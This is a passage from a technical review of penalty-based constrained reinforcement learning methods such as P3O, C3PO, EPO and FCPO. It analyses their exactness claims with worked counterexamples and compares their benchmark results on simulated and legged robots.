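Here the quadratic term acts only above the limit, while λ multiplies all cost. In the two-action problem with λ = 2, the objective is therefore 1.5 for every p from 0 to 0.25. This contradicts part of the paper's exactness theorem, which implies that if λ is correct and ρ is large enough, any feasible policy where the objective is flat should be a local solution. The policy p = 0.1 is feasible and the objective is flat there, but it is not a local solution because a higher p would earn more. The proof rewrites the objective in a form that matches APPO's objective instead of this one. Training can still recover, because λ falls while the cost is under the limit and p then rises again.

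Ding and colleagues update λ once per batch, while APPO updates it within each round of policy training. By default they set ρ equal to λ's learning rate, so the quadratic term is only a mild addition to an adaptive multiplier. A variant, PPO-EAL-m, changes the multiplier update to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d) + k_d·(change in J_C)).

They call the last term momentum regulation and describe it as derivative-like. But Stooke and Sohrabi use the name proportional control for a term that is proportional to the change in cost and added to the previous λ. This term damps the swings, unlike the ordinary momentum that Sohrabi and colleagues warn against.

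The extra term in PPO-EAL-m helped on the four-legged robot. Over five random seeds, PPO-EAL broke the torque limit on an average of 0.0084% of samples, above the allowed 0.005%. PPO-EAL-m averaged 0.0042% and earned slightly more reward, but two of its five policies clearly violated at least one limit.

Ding and colleagues also trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, then ran the policy on real hardware with no further training. The constraint allowed the contact force to exceed 15 newtons in at most 0.2% of samples. They compared their method only with plain PPO, so the experiment measures the benefit of having a force limit, not of using an adaptive multiplier to enforce it. Over 20 attempts, PPO-EAL succeeded 80% of the time and PPO 30%. In the successful attempts, the average peak force was 53 newtons with PPO, 29 with PPO-EAL and 22 with PPO-EAL-m. Peaks can be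 above 15 newtons even with the constraint because it limits how often the force exceeds that level, not by how much. When they moved the shaft outside the area used in training, PPO-EAL succeeded in about 80% of 20 attempts, while PPO failed every time.

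## How have later methods changed the penalty?

P3O's penalty is zero until the predicted cost passes the limit, then rises at a constant rate however large the violation is. Some later methods start the penalty earlier or smooth the corner at the limit, and others make the rate depend on the size of the violation. One group keeps the penalty but solves each update differently. Several of these changes give up exactness, including one from a paper that claims to keep it.

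### Moving the kink

P3O lets a feasible policy use all of its remaining cost allowance in a single update. C3PO, by Milosevic and colleagues, penalizes any update that uses more than a fraction w of that allowance.

C3PO grew out of C-TRPO, an earlier method by the same researchers. C-TRPO limits how far an update can move the policy, and its measure of distance includes a barrier that becomes infinite at the cost limit. Let b = d − J_C(π_k) be the remaining budget and x the predicted increase in cost. The barrier term is

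D = −x/b − log(1 − x/b).

For positive x, D depends only on x/b and rises with it. Keeping D below some bound is therefore the same as keeping x below a fixed fraction w of the budget. (For w = 0.05, the bound on D is about 0.0013.) C3PO applies a ReLU penalty to this simpler, linear constraint:

κ·max(0, x − min(b, w·b)).

When the policy is feasible, b is positive and the minimum is w·b. When the policy is over the limit, b is negative and the minimum is b, so the penalty is the same as P3O's, κ·max(0, x + J_C(π_k) − d). Setting w = 1 gives P3O's penalty for feasible policies too.

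The linear form also makes κ easier to set. With b = 10 and w = 0.05, the slope of D at the kink is 0.0053, so a penalty on D would need a factor about 190 times as large. The right factor would also change as the budget shrank.

Suppose the budget is 10, w is 0.05 and an update would raise the cost by 3. P3O applies no penalty. C3PO's kink is at 0.5, so its penalty is 2.5κ. If the update stops at the kink instead, the remaining budget is 9.5 and the next update can add 0.475. After n such updates the remaining budget is 10 × 0.95ⁿ, so the agent needs about 45 updates to use 90% of the original budget. With exact data the remaining budget shrinks toward zero, so limiting each update this way causes no permanent loss of return.

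#### Why approach the limit slowly?

In the earlier example of a logarithmic barrier, the best p was 0.25 − t/2. As t falls to zero, this solution approaches the limit along the central path. The path hardly matters in a finite CMDP, because the problem is a linear program with no bad local optima. With a neural network, the boundary of the feasible region can be curved and uneven. Milosevic and colleagues argue that an agent that reaches this boundary early is more likely to get stuck there at a poor policy, and that staying inside longer gives it more room to find a good one.

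The theory behind this argument covers C-TRPO with very small steps in a finite CMDP, where local optima aren't a problem. For neural networks, the argument rests on a sketch and on experiments, in which C3PO earned more reward than P3O overall. C3PO also copies only the pace of the central path, because its penalty doesn't affect the direction of an update that stays below the kink.

The moving kink can hold the policy only if κ exceeds the slope of the return at every point on the policy's path. In the problem with return 4√p, a κ of 6 is enough at the limit, where the slope is 4, but not at p = 0.01, where the slope is 20. An unrestricted update would jump from there to p = 0.11, where the slope falls to 6, and the agent would follow the kink only after that. This failure is mild because the policy is still well inside the limit.

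Noise in the measured cost has a more lasting effect. If the measured cost is 5 under the limit, the next update can add only 0.25, but if it is 5 over, the penalty pushes the update to cut the full 5. When these gaps are measurement errors, the cuts outweigh the increases. If every update lands exactly on its kink, the cost settles about 1.2 standard errors below the limit. With the earlier standard error of 5.5, that is a margin of 6 or 7 under a limit of 25. P3O with a large κ has a similar margin, but C3PO's margin depends on w instead of κ.

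### Rounding off the corner

Three other methods replace the ReLU with a curve whose slope increases gradually before the limit. Their papers argue that a penalty with no effect below the limit gives the agent no signal as it approaches, and that the sudden jump in slope at the limit makes training unstable.

*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) uses the softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, for its penalty, where x is the predicted cost minus the limit. The function is close to zero far below the limit and close to x far above it. Its slope at the limit is one half, and a larger β makes the bend there sharper.

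*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) introduced IP3O, which gives the agent a small bonus for staying under the limit. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is x when the cost is above the limit and α(e^(x/α) − 1), which is negative, when it is below. The bonus levels off at α, which is meant to stop the agent from becoming too cautious.

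*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from IPO's logarithmic barrier, whose slope is 1/(τ·slack), where slack is the distance below the limit. The slope reaches τ at a slack of 1/τ², and below that slack a straight line of slope τ replaces the barrier. The penalty is therefore finite everywhere, and training can start from an infeasible policy.

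All three are smooth at the limit, so they bring back the bias that the ReLU penalty removes. In the two-action problem, the agent stops where the penalty's slope equals λ = 2, and that point is no longer tied to the limit of 0.25:

| Penalty | Best p | Weight 3 | Weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, factor κ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| κ × softplus, β = 10 | 0.25 + ln(λ/(κ − λ))/β | 0.319 | 0.030 |
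| η × IP3O's curve, α = 0.1 | 0.25 − α·ln(η/λ) | 0.209 | 0.020 |
| Extended barrier, τ | 0.25 − 1/(λτ) | 0.083 | 0.225 |

The penalty weight is written as κ, η or τ. With a softplus penalty, the policy is exactly at the constraint limit only when κ is twice λ. The same condition applies to a ReLU penalty with noisy data.

With the first two curves, the agent keeps getting more cautious as the weight increases. A P3O user who is unsure about κ can choose a high value with little harm, but a user of these two penalties would also have to sharpen the corner. The extended barrier works better because raising τ makes it both steeper and sharper, but τ still has to exceed λ. If τ is below 2, the slope never reaches 2 and the agent always takes the risk.

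#### P2BPO's missing coefficient

The softplus alone has a slope below 1 everywhere, so it cannot enforce a limit whose multiplier is 2. Dey and colleagues define a coefficient that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it, but they leave this coefficient out of the final loss. In the two-action problem, an agent minimizing that loss would always take the risk.

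P2BPO's performance theorem doesn't rule this out. Under the theorem, the best value of P2BPO's loss is at most m·ln 2/β above that of the constrained problem, where m is the number of limits. With p = 1, the loss is about −2.25, compared with −1.5 at the constrained optimum, so the theorem holds even though the cost is four times the limit.

With the coefficient included, P2BPO would become an adaptive-multiplier method. The coefficient stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, where the softplus has half its full slope, so the coefficient settles at 2λ. The penalty would be exact again, but only because the coefficient adapts. When Milosevic and colleagues ran P2BPO, its costs were so high that they left it out of their summary charts. They suggest that the missing coefficient may explain the high costs.

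In their own tests, Dey and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, P2BPO earned the highest reward among the methods that met the cost limit of 25. On the eighth, its average cost was 27. On a task where a simulated car follows a circle, P2BPO earned a reward of 1,275 at a cost of 25, while P3O earned 527 at a cost of 17.

On the Humanoid running task, P2BPO earned a reward of 4,632 and P3O earned 2,562, but every method had a cost of zero. At zero cost, neither the limit nor a ReLU penalty is active. Two Lagrangian methods also differed widely, earning 1,496 and 4,412. At least some of the differences between methods must therefore come from something other than how they penalize violations at the end of training.

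Dey and colleagues also varied β on that task and preferred β = 10. With β = 1, the cost oscillated and the reward was low, while with β = 100, the cost fluctuated around the limit. Their x is measured per step, so if γ is 0.99, β = 10 spreads the corner over roughly 10 units of discounted cost on each side of the limit.

#### IP3O's exactness claim

Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O reaches a solution of the constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The two-action problem is a counterexample. With η = 3 and α = 0.1, the best p is 0.209 and the return is 1.42, while the constrained optimum has a return of 1.5. With η = 2, the constrained optimum maximizes the penalized objective, but so does every other p from 0.25 to 1. No value of η gives the penalized problem the same solutions as the constrained one.

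A second theorem in the same paper bounds the error. The bonus adds a term η·α·|log h| to this bound, where h is a small number that sets where the bonus stops growing. Hazra and colleagues say they didn't need this cutoff in practice, but without it h is zero and the bound is infinite.

IP3O had the fewest violations overall on two of three sets of benchmark tasks and came close to the best on the third. The bonus size α was 0.5, 1 and 0.1 respectively. On the navigation tasks, the policy earned more reward with α = 0.1 but often exceeded the limit. The IP3O paper reports that α = 0.5 gave the best compliance on two running tasks and that higher values helped little.

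The large effect of α is surprising because, on the scale of the published loss, α = 0.5 confines most of the bonus to costs within one or two units of a limit of 25, a range smaller than the likely sampling error in the measured cost. The code may scale the cost differently, or measurement noise may interact with the curve in some other way.

#### The barrier with an exploration bonus

Yang and colleagues also add an extra reward, or bonus, for exploring near the limit. The bonus grows with the absolute value of an action's cost advantage, so it doesn't distinguish actions that raise the cost from actions that lower it. In the two-action problem at p = 0.25, the cost advantage is 0.75 for the risky action and −0.25 for the safe one, so the risky action gets the larger bonus. The bonus therefore rewards an unsafe deviation here, although Yang and colleagues write that it doesn't reward such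 deviations.

They acknowledge that the penalty is no longer exact, and they bound the gap between the two problems by m/τ plus a term for the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, the return in the two-action problem falls short by exactly 1/τ.

Another of their results cannot hold as stated. They claim that for any starting policy, the method's total violation during training is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound. But if the limit is so loose that no policy can exceed it, both totals are zero.

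Their method uses a trust-region update instead of PPO's clipped loss. They tested it on four running tasks with six random seeds, setting each cost limit at half the cost an unconstrained agent incurred. It had the highest return among the methods that met the limit on all four. On Walker, for example, its return was 3,572 and its cost was 313, with a limit of 333. Its costs were 3% to 6% under the limits, as a barrier with a fairly large τ should produce. They did not include P3O, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the barrier improves on the ReLU penalty.

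### Making the penalty depend on the violation

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, object that a straight-line penalty is too weak when the violation is severe. Their method, EPO, mixes a linear and a quadratic penalty:

(1/μ)·[a·x + (1 − a)·x²],

where x is the violation after normalization and 1/μ plays the role of κ. The mixing weight a is 1 for violations up to 0.5, one half between 0.5 and 1, and 0 above 1. At x = 3, the penalty's slope is therefore six times that of a ReLU penalty with the same factor. Close to the limit the penalty is an ordinary ReLU, so exactness survives when 1/μ exceeds the largest multiplier.

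The "penalty metric network" in the title consists of two networks that predict how far future cost exceeds the limit and the square of that excess. EPO doesn't learn the mixing weight, which follows the fixed rule above, or the penalty factor μ, which the user still has to schedule.

PPO-style methods limit the size of each update, which may reduce the benefit of the stronger slope. In the earlier example of a step inside a disc, a κ of 20 already achieved 99.9% of the largest possible reduction in cost, so raising the slope further would barely change the step. EPO's quadratic part is more useful when κ is small or when the update size isn't limited.

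#### What EPO's code optimizes

The practical version of EPO gives up the kink. Gao and colleagues replace the violation x with a softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), and multiply the penalty factor by eˣ. With a = 1, the penalty's slope is then

(1/μ)·e^(2x)/(1 + eˣ).

At the limit, the slope is half of 1/μ. With λ = 2 and 1/μ = 20, the slope doesn't fall to 2 until about one normalized unit below the limit. The training procedure keeps lowering μ, so this margin grows. For this version, Gao and colleagues claim only that the policy reaches the feasible region, and the formula supports no stronger claim.

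Independent results are consistent with the bias on some tasks but not others. When Belouadah and colleagues ran EPO with a cost limit of 25, its costs were between 11 and 19 on five running tasks, but between 24 and 25.2 on four navigation tasks.

The published loss also takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped cost terms, whereas P3O takes the maximum. With the minimum, the penalty stops acting on a high-cost action once that action has become much more likely. The minimum may be a misprint.

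Gao and colleagues tested EPO on eight tasks with three seeds. It reached the limit faster than the other methods when training started from an infeasible policy. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on two running tasks, but its cost swung widely. In a separate test on one navigation task, the mixed penalty did better than the linear or quadratic part alone, and the softplus version trained more steadily than the ReLU version. Training can be steadier even when the optimum is biased, because a policy that settles below the limit crosses it less often.

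#### Scaling by the slope of the cost

CSPO addresses a different weakness, because the right correction depends on both the size of the violation and how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost. Suppose two policies both exceed the cost limit by 10. If the first policy's cost gradient has length 2, the nearest feasible parameters are about 10/2 = 5 away. If the second policy's has length 20, they are only about 10/20 = 0.5 away.

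A plain gradient step on a ReLU penalty does the opposite of what these distances call for. The step is ten times longer for the second policy, and it cuts the cost 100 times as much. (Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale gradients, reduce this difference.) Belouadah and colleagues therefore use the penalty

(f/2)·max(0, g)²/‖∇g‖²,

where g is the predicted cost minus the limit, ‖∇g‖ is the length of its gradient at the start of the update, and f is a fraction between 0 and 1. A full gradient step on this term covers a fraction f of the distance to the limit for both policies. The correction also stays the same if the designer changes the units of cost, which a fixed κ doesn't.

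An adaptive multiplier supplies the missing slope at the limit, as in the augmented Lagrangian, so the constrained optimum remains optimal as long as the multiplier is correct. In the two-action problem with λ = 2, the combined objective is flat below the limit, like the PPO-EAL objective of Ding and colleagues.

The penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the cost falls. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the violation whenever the violation is above a threshold proportional to 1/f. They give no such guarantee below the threshold, where the reward gradient can still increase the cost until the multiplier has grown.

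CSPO's average cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks tested. On each of the four navigation tasks, its reward was the highest of any method that met the limit, though some margins were small. On PointGoal, its reward was 23.8, compared with 23.1 for APPO, which uses a multiplier and a quadratic term without the scaling. On the HalfCheetah running task, CSPO's reward was 2,008, lower than the 2,871 for FOCOPS, which also met the limit.

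Recovery speed still varied with the scaling in place. On the Humanoid task, returning to the feasible region took an average of 2.3 training rounds where the cost gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large. Belouadah and colleagues describe the slower recovery as deliberate caution that preserves reward. Another likely reason is that where the cost is more sensitive to the parameters, steps meant to increase reward also raise the cost more.

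### Keeping the ReLU and changing the solver

FCPO, by Sun and colleagues, leaves the penalty as it is. For each cost, they introduce a slack variable ξ and require that

predicted cost − limit + ξ = 0.

ξ is positive when the policy is under the limit and negative when it is over. They then add σ·max(0, −ξ) to the loss and keep each update inside a trust region. Substituting for ξ gives P3O's ReLU penalty with κ = σ, so the exactness threshold is the same.

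The slack variable lets them separate the policy from the kink. They use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three steps. With c for the predicted cost minus the limit and ρ for a positive constant, the steps are:

1. change the policy to minimize the reward loss plus (ρ/2)(c + ξ + λ/ρ)²;
2. change ξ to minimize σ·max(0, −ξ) plus the same square;
3. add ρ(c + ξ) to the multiplier λ.

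The policy step contains only a smooth square. The kink appears only in the second step, which has a simple formula.

In the two-action problem with ρ = 20, λ and ξ both start at 0. If σ = 3, ξ stays at zero and p goes from 0.35 to 0.25, as it did with the augmented Lagrangian. If σ = 1.5, the first step is the same, but λ can't rise above 1.5. The second step gives p = 0.30, and p then increases by 0.025 each step until the agent always takes the risk. ADMM finds the solution of the penalized problem smoothly, but that solution still violates the constraint if σ is too small.

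#### Does the violation always fall?

The main theorem for FCPO applies to an idealized algorithm in which each update includes worst-case allowances for the error from using the old policy's states, and the optimizer solves the resulting problem fully. According to the theorem, if σ is large enough, the penalized objective never gets worse, a feasible policy stays feasible while its return improves, and an infeasible policy's violation never grows.

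The first claim holds for any σ. The worst-case estimate is never better than the true objective and equals it at the current policy, so an update that improves the estimate also improves the true objective.

The claim about violation is stronger and depends on σ. In the two-action problem, where using the old policy's states causes no error, an update from p = 0.3 with σ = 1.5 goes to p = 1. This improves the penalized objective from 1.525 to 1.875 but increases the violation from 0.05 to 0.75. With σ = 3, the update goes to p = 0.25 instead.

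So σ has to be large enough at every policy that training passes through, not only at the optimum. For a neural network, there may be no such value. Suppose the policy is over the limit at a point where no small change in the parameters lowers the cost, but some change raises the return. A small step in that direction raises the return in proportion to its length, but raises the cost only in proportion to its square. For any finite σ, a short enough step therefore improves the penalized objective while making the violation worse.

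The algorithm that Sun and colleagues ran is also further from the theorem. They dropped the worst-case allowances because these make the steps very small, and used PPO's clipping with a cap on divergence instead. (The published loss has the reward advantage in the cost term and omits the limit, presumably by mistake.)

#### FCPO's results

On six of eight tasks, FCPO had the highest reward among the methods that met the cost limit of 25. On the other two, both navigation tasks, its average cost was about 30. P3O's and CPO's results on CarCircle are identical, including the standard deviations, so one of them is probably a copying error.

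These costs are hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues trained with a single random seed and tested each policy by always choosing its most likely action. In the two-action problem, a policy at the constrained optimum takes the risk a quarter of the time. In this kind of test, it would never take the risk and would have a cost of zero, whereas a policy with p = 0.6 would always take it.

Removing the randomness may have had a large effect. On the Humanoid task, FCPO's costs were between 24 and 26 in the test of different penalty factors described earlier, but 6 in the main comparison. On PointCircle, the reward was about 47 during training and 96 in the main comparison, and Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to removing the randomness. A cost limit on a randomized policy is weak evidence about the cost of its deterministic version, and FCPO's penalty, like P3O's, constrains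 only the randomized policy.

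## What do the experiments show?

P3O performed best in the paper that introduced it. In later comparisons, it stays near or under the cost limit on most running tasks but earns very little reward on navigation tasks that other methods can do. It also works on legged robots, though usually not as well as the method the testers preferred. Most of these comparisons come from papers that propose or favor a rival method, and some use a loss that differs from P3O's published loss.

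### The original results

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, a method that first finds the best nearby policy and then fits the network to it. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds on AntCircle and on PointGather, a version of the apple-and-bomb task described earlier. The table gives return / cost.

| Method | AntCircle, limit 50 | PointGather, limit 0.5 |
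|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 / 46.2 | 4.57 / 0.51 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 / 34.5 | 3.14 / 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 / 57.7 | 3.11 / 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 / 27.7 | 3.49 / 0.48 |

P3O had the highest return on both tasks. Its cost on PointGather was slightly over the limit, but by much less than the uncertainty of ±0.10.

The paper reports that P3O's return is higher than PPO-Lagrangian's by 24% on AntCircle and 23% on PointGather. These figures are roughly the gap in return divided by P3O's own return. Dividing by PPO-Lagrangian's return, as is usual, gives 34% and 31%, so the paper understates the gain. P3O's lead over FOCOPS on AntCircle is less certain, because the gap in return is 22 and the 95% interval for the difference is about ±23.

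PPO-Lagrangian's cost on AntCircle was 27.7, just over half the limit. Its multiplier keeps falling while the cost is under the limit, so training would probably not have settled there. Zhang and colleagues report that its learning curves fluctuated the most. They list a single starting multiplier (1) and a single learning rate (0.05) for all tasks, and better values might have closed part of the gap.

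Another experiment gave P3O two limits at once, on a task with hazards and pillars. When the loss included only the hazard term, the agent kept hazard contact under its limit but hit too many pillars, and the reverse happened with only the pillar term. With both terms, it met both limits but earned a lower return. The pillar limit had no effect at first, because an untrained agent rarely reaches a pillar. It became active partway through training, as the agent got faster, and P3O coped with the change. The only other method tested was PPO with no limits, so the experiment shows that the extra terms work but not that P3O handles two limits better than other methods.

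### Two later benchmarks

OmniSafe's benchmark covers 14 tasks with a limit of 25. Training again lasted 10 million steps, and the published script lists five seeds. P3O earned less than PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of the 14 tasks, all except Hopper. Its average cost was over the limit on 10 tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian. Here are six of the tasks, again as return / cost:

| Task | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO, no limit |
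|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2637 / 20.7 | 3262 / 12.1 | 5978 / 958 |
| HalfCheetah | 2118 / 27.6 | 2946 / 3.4 | 6922 / 919 |
| Hopper | 1232 / 16.3 | 962 / 14.0 | 2337 / 550 |
| Humanoid | 6342 / 126.4 | 6624 / 5.9 | 9116 / 960 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.6 / 31.1 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 25.4 / 55.7 |
| CarGoal1 | −1.1 / 50.6 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 33.4 / 58.1 |

On ten of the 14 tasks, P3O had both a lower return and a higher cost. A different trade-off between reward and safety can't explain this, because it would have improved either the return or the cost.

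The count of 13 overstates how badly P3O lost. PPO-Lagrangian's return was below 5 on six of the eight navigation tasks, so both methods nearly failed there. PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are more informative because PPO-Lagrangian learned something useful on both and P3O did not.

The costs are also very noisy. P3O's cost on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 194, larger than its mean of 126. Four runs at about 30 and one at about 510 would give roughly those figures. If the standard deviation is across five runs, the difference in cost from PPO-Lagrangian is only about 1.4 standard errors. The difference in return on PointGoal1 is more than 3 standard errors, so chance is a much less likely explanation for P3O's failure there.

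Milosevic and colleagues introduced C3PO, a variant of P3O that approaches the limit gradually. In their experiments, they ran P3O with the parameters recommended in the original P3O paper. They used eight tasks, five seeds, a limit of 25 and 10 million steps. C-TRPO is their earlier trust-region method.

| Task | C3PO | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3043 / 15.0 | 3122 / 21.2 | 3210 / 28.9 | 3106 / 25.1 | 3019 / 13.2 |
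| HalfCheetah | 2458 / 13.3 | 3020 / 27.0 | 3033 / 23.2 | 2824 / 23.1 | 2841 / 12.1 |
| Humanoid | 5389 / 1.2 | 5492 / 4.2 | 5814 / 12.7 | 5569 / 16.2 | 5746 / 12.2 |
| Hopper | 1674 / 9.9 | 1633 / 14.6 | 240 / 38.8 | 1696 / 25.7 | 1621 / 17.7 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 0.3 / 39.2 | 1.1 / 33.5 | 1.1 / 34.0 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 19.3 / 23.3 |
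| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 30.9 / 31.7 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 29.5 / 20.2 |
| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 0.6 / 18.2 | 0.7 / 28.9 | 1.0 / 25.3 |

P3O looks much better on the first four tasks, which all involve running or hopping. On Ant, it had the highest return of any method that met the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, it came within half a percent of PPO-Lagrangian's return, though its cost was 2 over the limit.

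The results table in Milosevic and colleagues' paper only partly supports their claim that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the limits. P3O earned more than C3PO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. C3PO's large gains are on navigation tasks, and its best-looking score there, 23.8 on PointGoal, came with a cost 52% over the limit. CPO also exceeded the limit on PointGoal, and C-TRPO scored highest among the methods that met it, with 19.3. RacecarCircle and PointPush are better evidence for C3PO, because it met the limit on both and earned far more than P3O.

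The PointPush result is weak evidence against P3O in particular, since even PPO with no limit earned only 0.9 there. The RacecarCircle result is stronger evidence, because P3O earned almost nothing while three other methods earned about 30. P3O had been the best method on AntCircle, another circling task.

#### Too cautious, or badly trained?

P3O's cost on PointGoal was 17.1, about 8 under the limit. The earlier calculation for noisy cost estimates gave a similar margin for κ = 20, so one possible explanation is that P3O simply traded return for safety.

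Most of P3O's missing return comes from a failure to learn the task, not from the margin. Suppose a robot follows C-TRPO's policy in a random 73% of episodes and stands still outside the hazards in the rest. Its average cost is 17.1, the same as P3O's, and its average return is about 14, but P3O's return was 5.7. The same calculation for RacecarCircle gives a return of about 19 at P3O's cost, but P3O's return was 0.9.

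OmniSafe's results on PointGoal1 fit this too. P3O got almost no reward there, and its costs averaged 31 with a standard deviation of 80. A robot that hardly moves could produce these numbers, because it would usually incur no cost but would incur one at every time step if it came to rest inside a hazard. This is a guess from the averages, and recordings of the robot's path would show whether it is right.

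P3O's very low navigation reward in the FCPO comparison suggests the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues had reported good results for P3O on PointGoal, including better cost control than CPO, but they published only learning curves for that task.

### Legged robots

*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* describes P3O as recognized for its stability and practical effectiveness in robotics. Results from direct comparisons on robots are less favorable, but P3O doesn't collapse there as it does in navigation.

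#### Eleven limits on a four-legged robot

Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, Raibo, for 1.6 billion time steps under 11 limits. They compared P3O with their version of IPO, the logarithmic-barrier method. Rewards in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better. IPO scored −0.242 (standard deviation 0.007) and P3O scored −0.271 (standard deviation 0.012). IPO also did slightly better on a measure of how well the robot crosses rough terrain (0.81 against 0.78), but that gap is smaller than the spread.

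The two methods used their allowances very differently:

| Quantity | Limit | P3O | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions out of range | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Unwanted body velocity | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Foot velocity during contact | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Left–right asymmetry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

P3O's costs settled at these four limits, to the precision reported, and Kim and colleagues report that it violated limits in some cases. They attribute the violations to the ReLU, which, unlike a barrier, applies no penalty once the limit is met.

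An exact penalty is supposed to let the policy settle at the limit, and a designer who wants a margin can set a stricter limit. P3O's lower reward is more surprising, because IPO's policy also satisfies all of the limits, so a perfect optimizer of P3O's objective would have scored at least as well. P3O must have stopped at a worse policy. IPO's barrier may have guided training better, as Kim and colleagues argue, but they also replaced IPO's original optimizer with TRPO, PPO's predecessor, which checks each step before accepting it. If they ran P3O with PPO's clipping, the two methods differed in their optimizers as well as in how they enforced the limits.

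IPO's advantage also depended on its setting t, which was 100 in this comparison. With t = 1,000, the unwanted body velocity rose to 0.45, over the limit of 0.35. With t = 10, the joint-position cost fell to 0.004, less than a fifth of its limit.

#### Normalized P3O against CaT

On the four-legged robot Solo-12, N-P3O broke the torque limit far more often than CaT. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained four seeds of each method on flat ground in simulation. CaT's reward was 682.9 and N-P3O's was 593.2, a gap nearly twice N-P3O's standard deviation of 49.5.

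The researchers reproduced N-P3O themselves and had to change the task because N-P3O had trouble converging. They merged constraints of the same type into groups and turned two foot-contact constraints into rewards. The trouble converging is a weakness of N-P3O in a problem with so many constraints.

The violation figures need more care because N-P3O's cost measured how large violations were, while the reported score counts how often they occurred. A policy can lower its cost by making violations smaller without making them rarer. Chane-Sane and colleagues also suggest that CaT learns faster. They compared the methods after 2,000 rounds of training, which takes about an hour, so N-P3O might have caught up later.

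Lee and colleagues had been more positive about N-P3O, which removed nearly all joint-velocity violations on ANYmal C with only about 3% less reward than ordinary PPO. They also ran a modified P3O on a wheeled four-legged robot. Chane-Sane and colleagues credit their work with safer policies and easier reward tuning, but object to the added complexity. The two results are compatible, since Lee and colleagues' comparison limited joint velocity, while Solo-12 had dozens of limits and weak motors.

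#### Energy use in a small humanoid

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a 70 cm tall humanoid robot, to walk at 0.1 meters per second. They set limits of 60 joules on energy use and 0.05 on gait asymmetry. They ran ten seeds of each method, twice as many as most of the other studies.

P3O with κ = 1 met both limits and needed little tuning. It reached the asymmetry limit quickly but took more iterations to converge than PPO-Lagrangian, which Huang and colleagues chose for the real robot. This may seem surprising, since a fixed penalty acts at full strength from the first update. P3O may have been slower because a single κ multiplied two costs on very different scales. Unless the code rescales them, exceeding the energy limit by one joule adds the same penalty as exceeding the asymmetry limit by 1, which is 20 times that limit.

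The other methods had clearer problems. IPO exceeded the energy limit with a barrier weight of 1. Raising the weight to 10 brought it within the limit but shortened its episodes, which suggests less stable walking. CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and cutting whichever cost is over its limit, met the limits but trained unsteadily. IPO beat P3O on Raibo but lost to it on BRUCE. Kim and colleagues had added moving limits to IPO, which may explain much of the difference.

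Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary PPO with an energy penalty in the reward, using nine coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. With low coefficients the robot didn't save enough energy, and with high ones it fell. The two-action problem illustrated the same difficulty with a fixed penalty on all cost. P3O's κ was also fixed, but it applied only above a threshold, and the value they chose worked.

### Several losses called P3O

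*Arm-Constrained Curriculum Learning for Loco-Manipulation of the Wheel-Legged Robot (2024)* trains a wheeled robot with an arm, using an algorithm named P3O. For each cost, the formula adds IPO's logarithmic barrier, log(d − J_C)/t, to a version of PPO that penalizes KL divergence instead of clipping. It has no ReLU and no κ, so the robot's results are evidence about logarithmic barriers, not exact penalties.

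The formula in *ECO* is closer to the original but still different. It applies the ReLU to the cost return plus the amount by which the recorded cost exceeds the limit. The original adds that excess to a predicted *change* in cost, which is zero at the start of an update. Taken literally, *ECO*'s version counts the cost twice, so its penalty starts when the cost reaches half the limit, at 30 joules instead of 60.

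The code may well be correct. Two other formulas in the paper have the wrong sign, which leaves the barrier undefined for every feasible policy and makes the multiplier fall when the robot exceeds a limit. Huang and colleagues also report that P3O's energy use was comparable to PPO-Lagrangian's, which would be surprising if P3O's penalty had started at 30 joules. But a reader would need to see the code to compare κ = 1 here with κ = 20 elsewhere.

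### Why do the studies disagree?

The original experiments and the two later benchmarks all used 10 million steps, so training length can't explain the gap between their results. OmniSafe's default batches of 20,000 steps give P3O about 500 updates, compared with about 330 on AntCircle in the original paper. Training length could still matter on the robots, where P3O seems to learn slowly.

Random seeds explain some of the differences in cost between the two benchmarks, such as P3O's 126 on Humanoid in one and 4 in the other. They don't explain the low returns in navigation, which appear in both benchmarks with modest spreads. Chance alone also doesn't explain the difference in P3O's returns on HalfCheetah, which were 2,118 in OmniSafe's benchmark and 3,020 in that of Milosevic and colleagues. That gap is about three times the larger of the two reported spreads.

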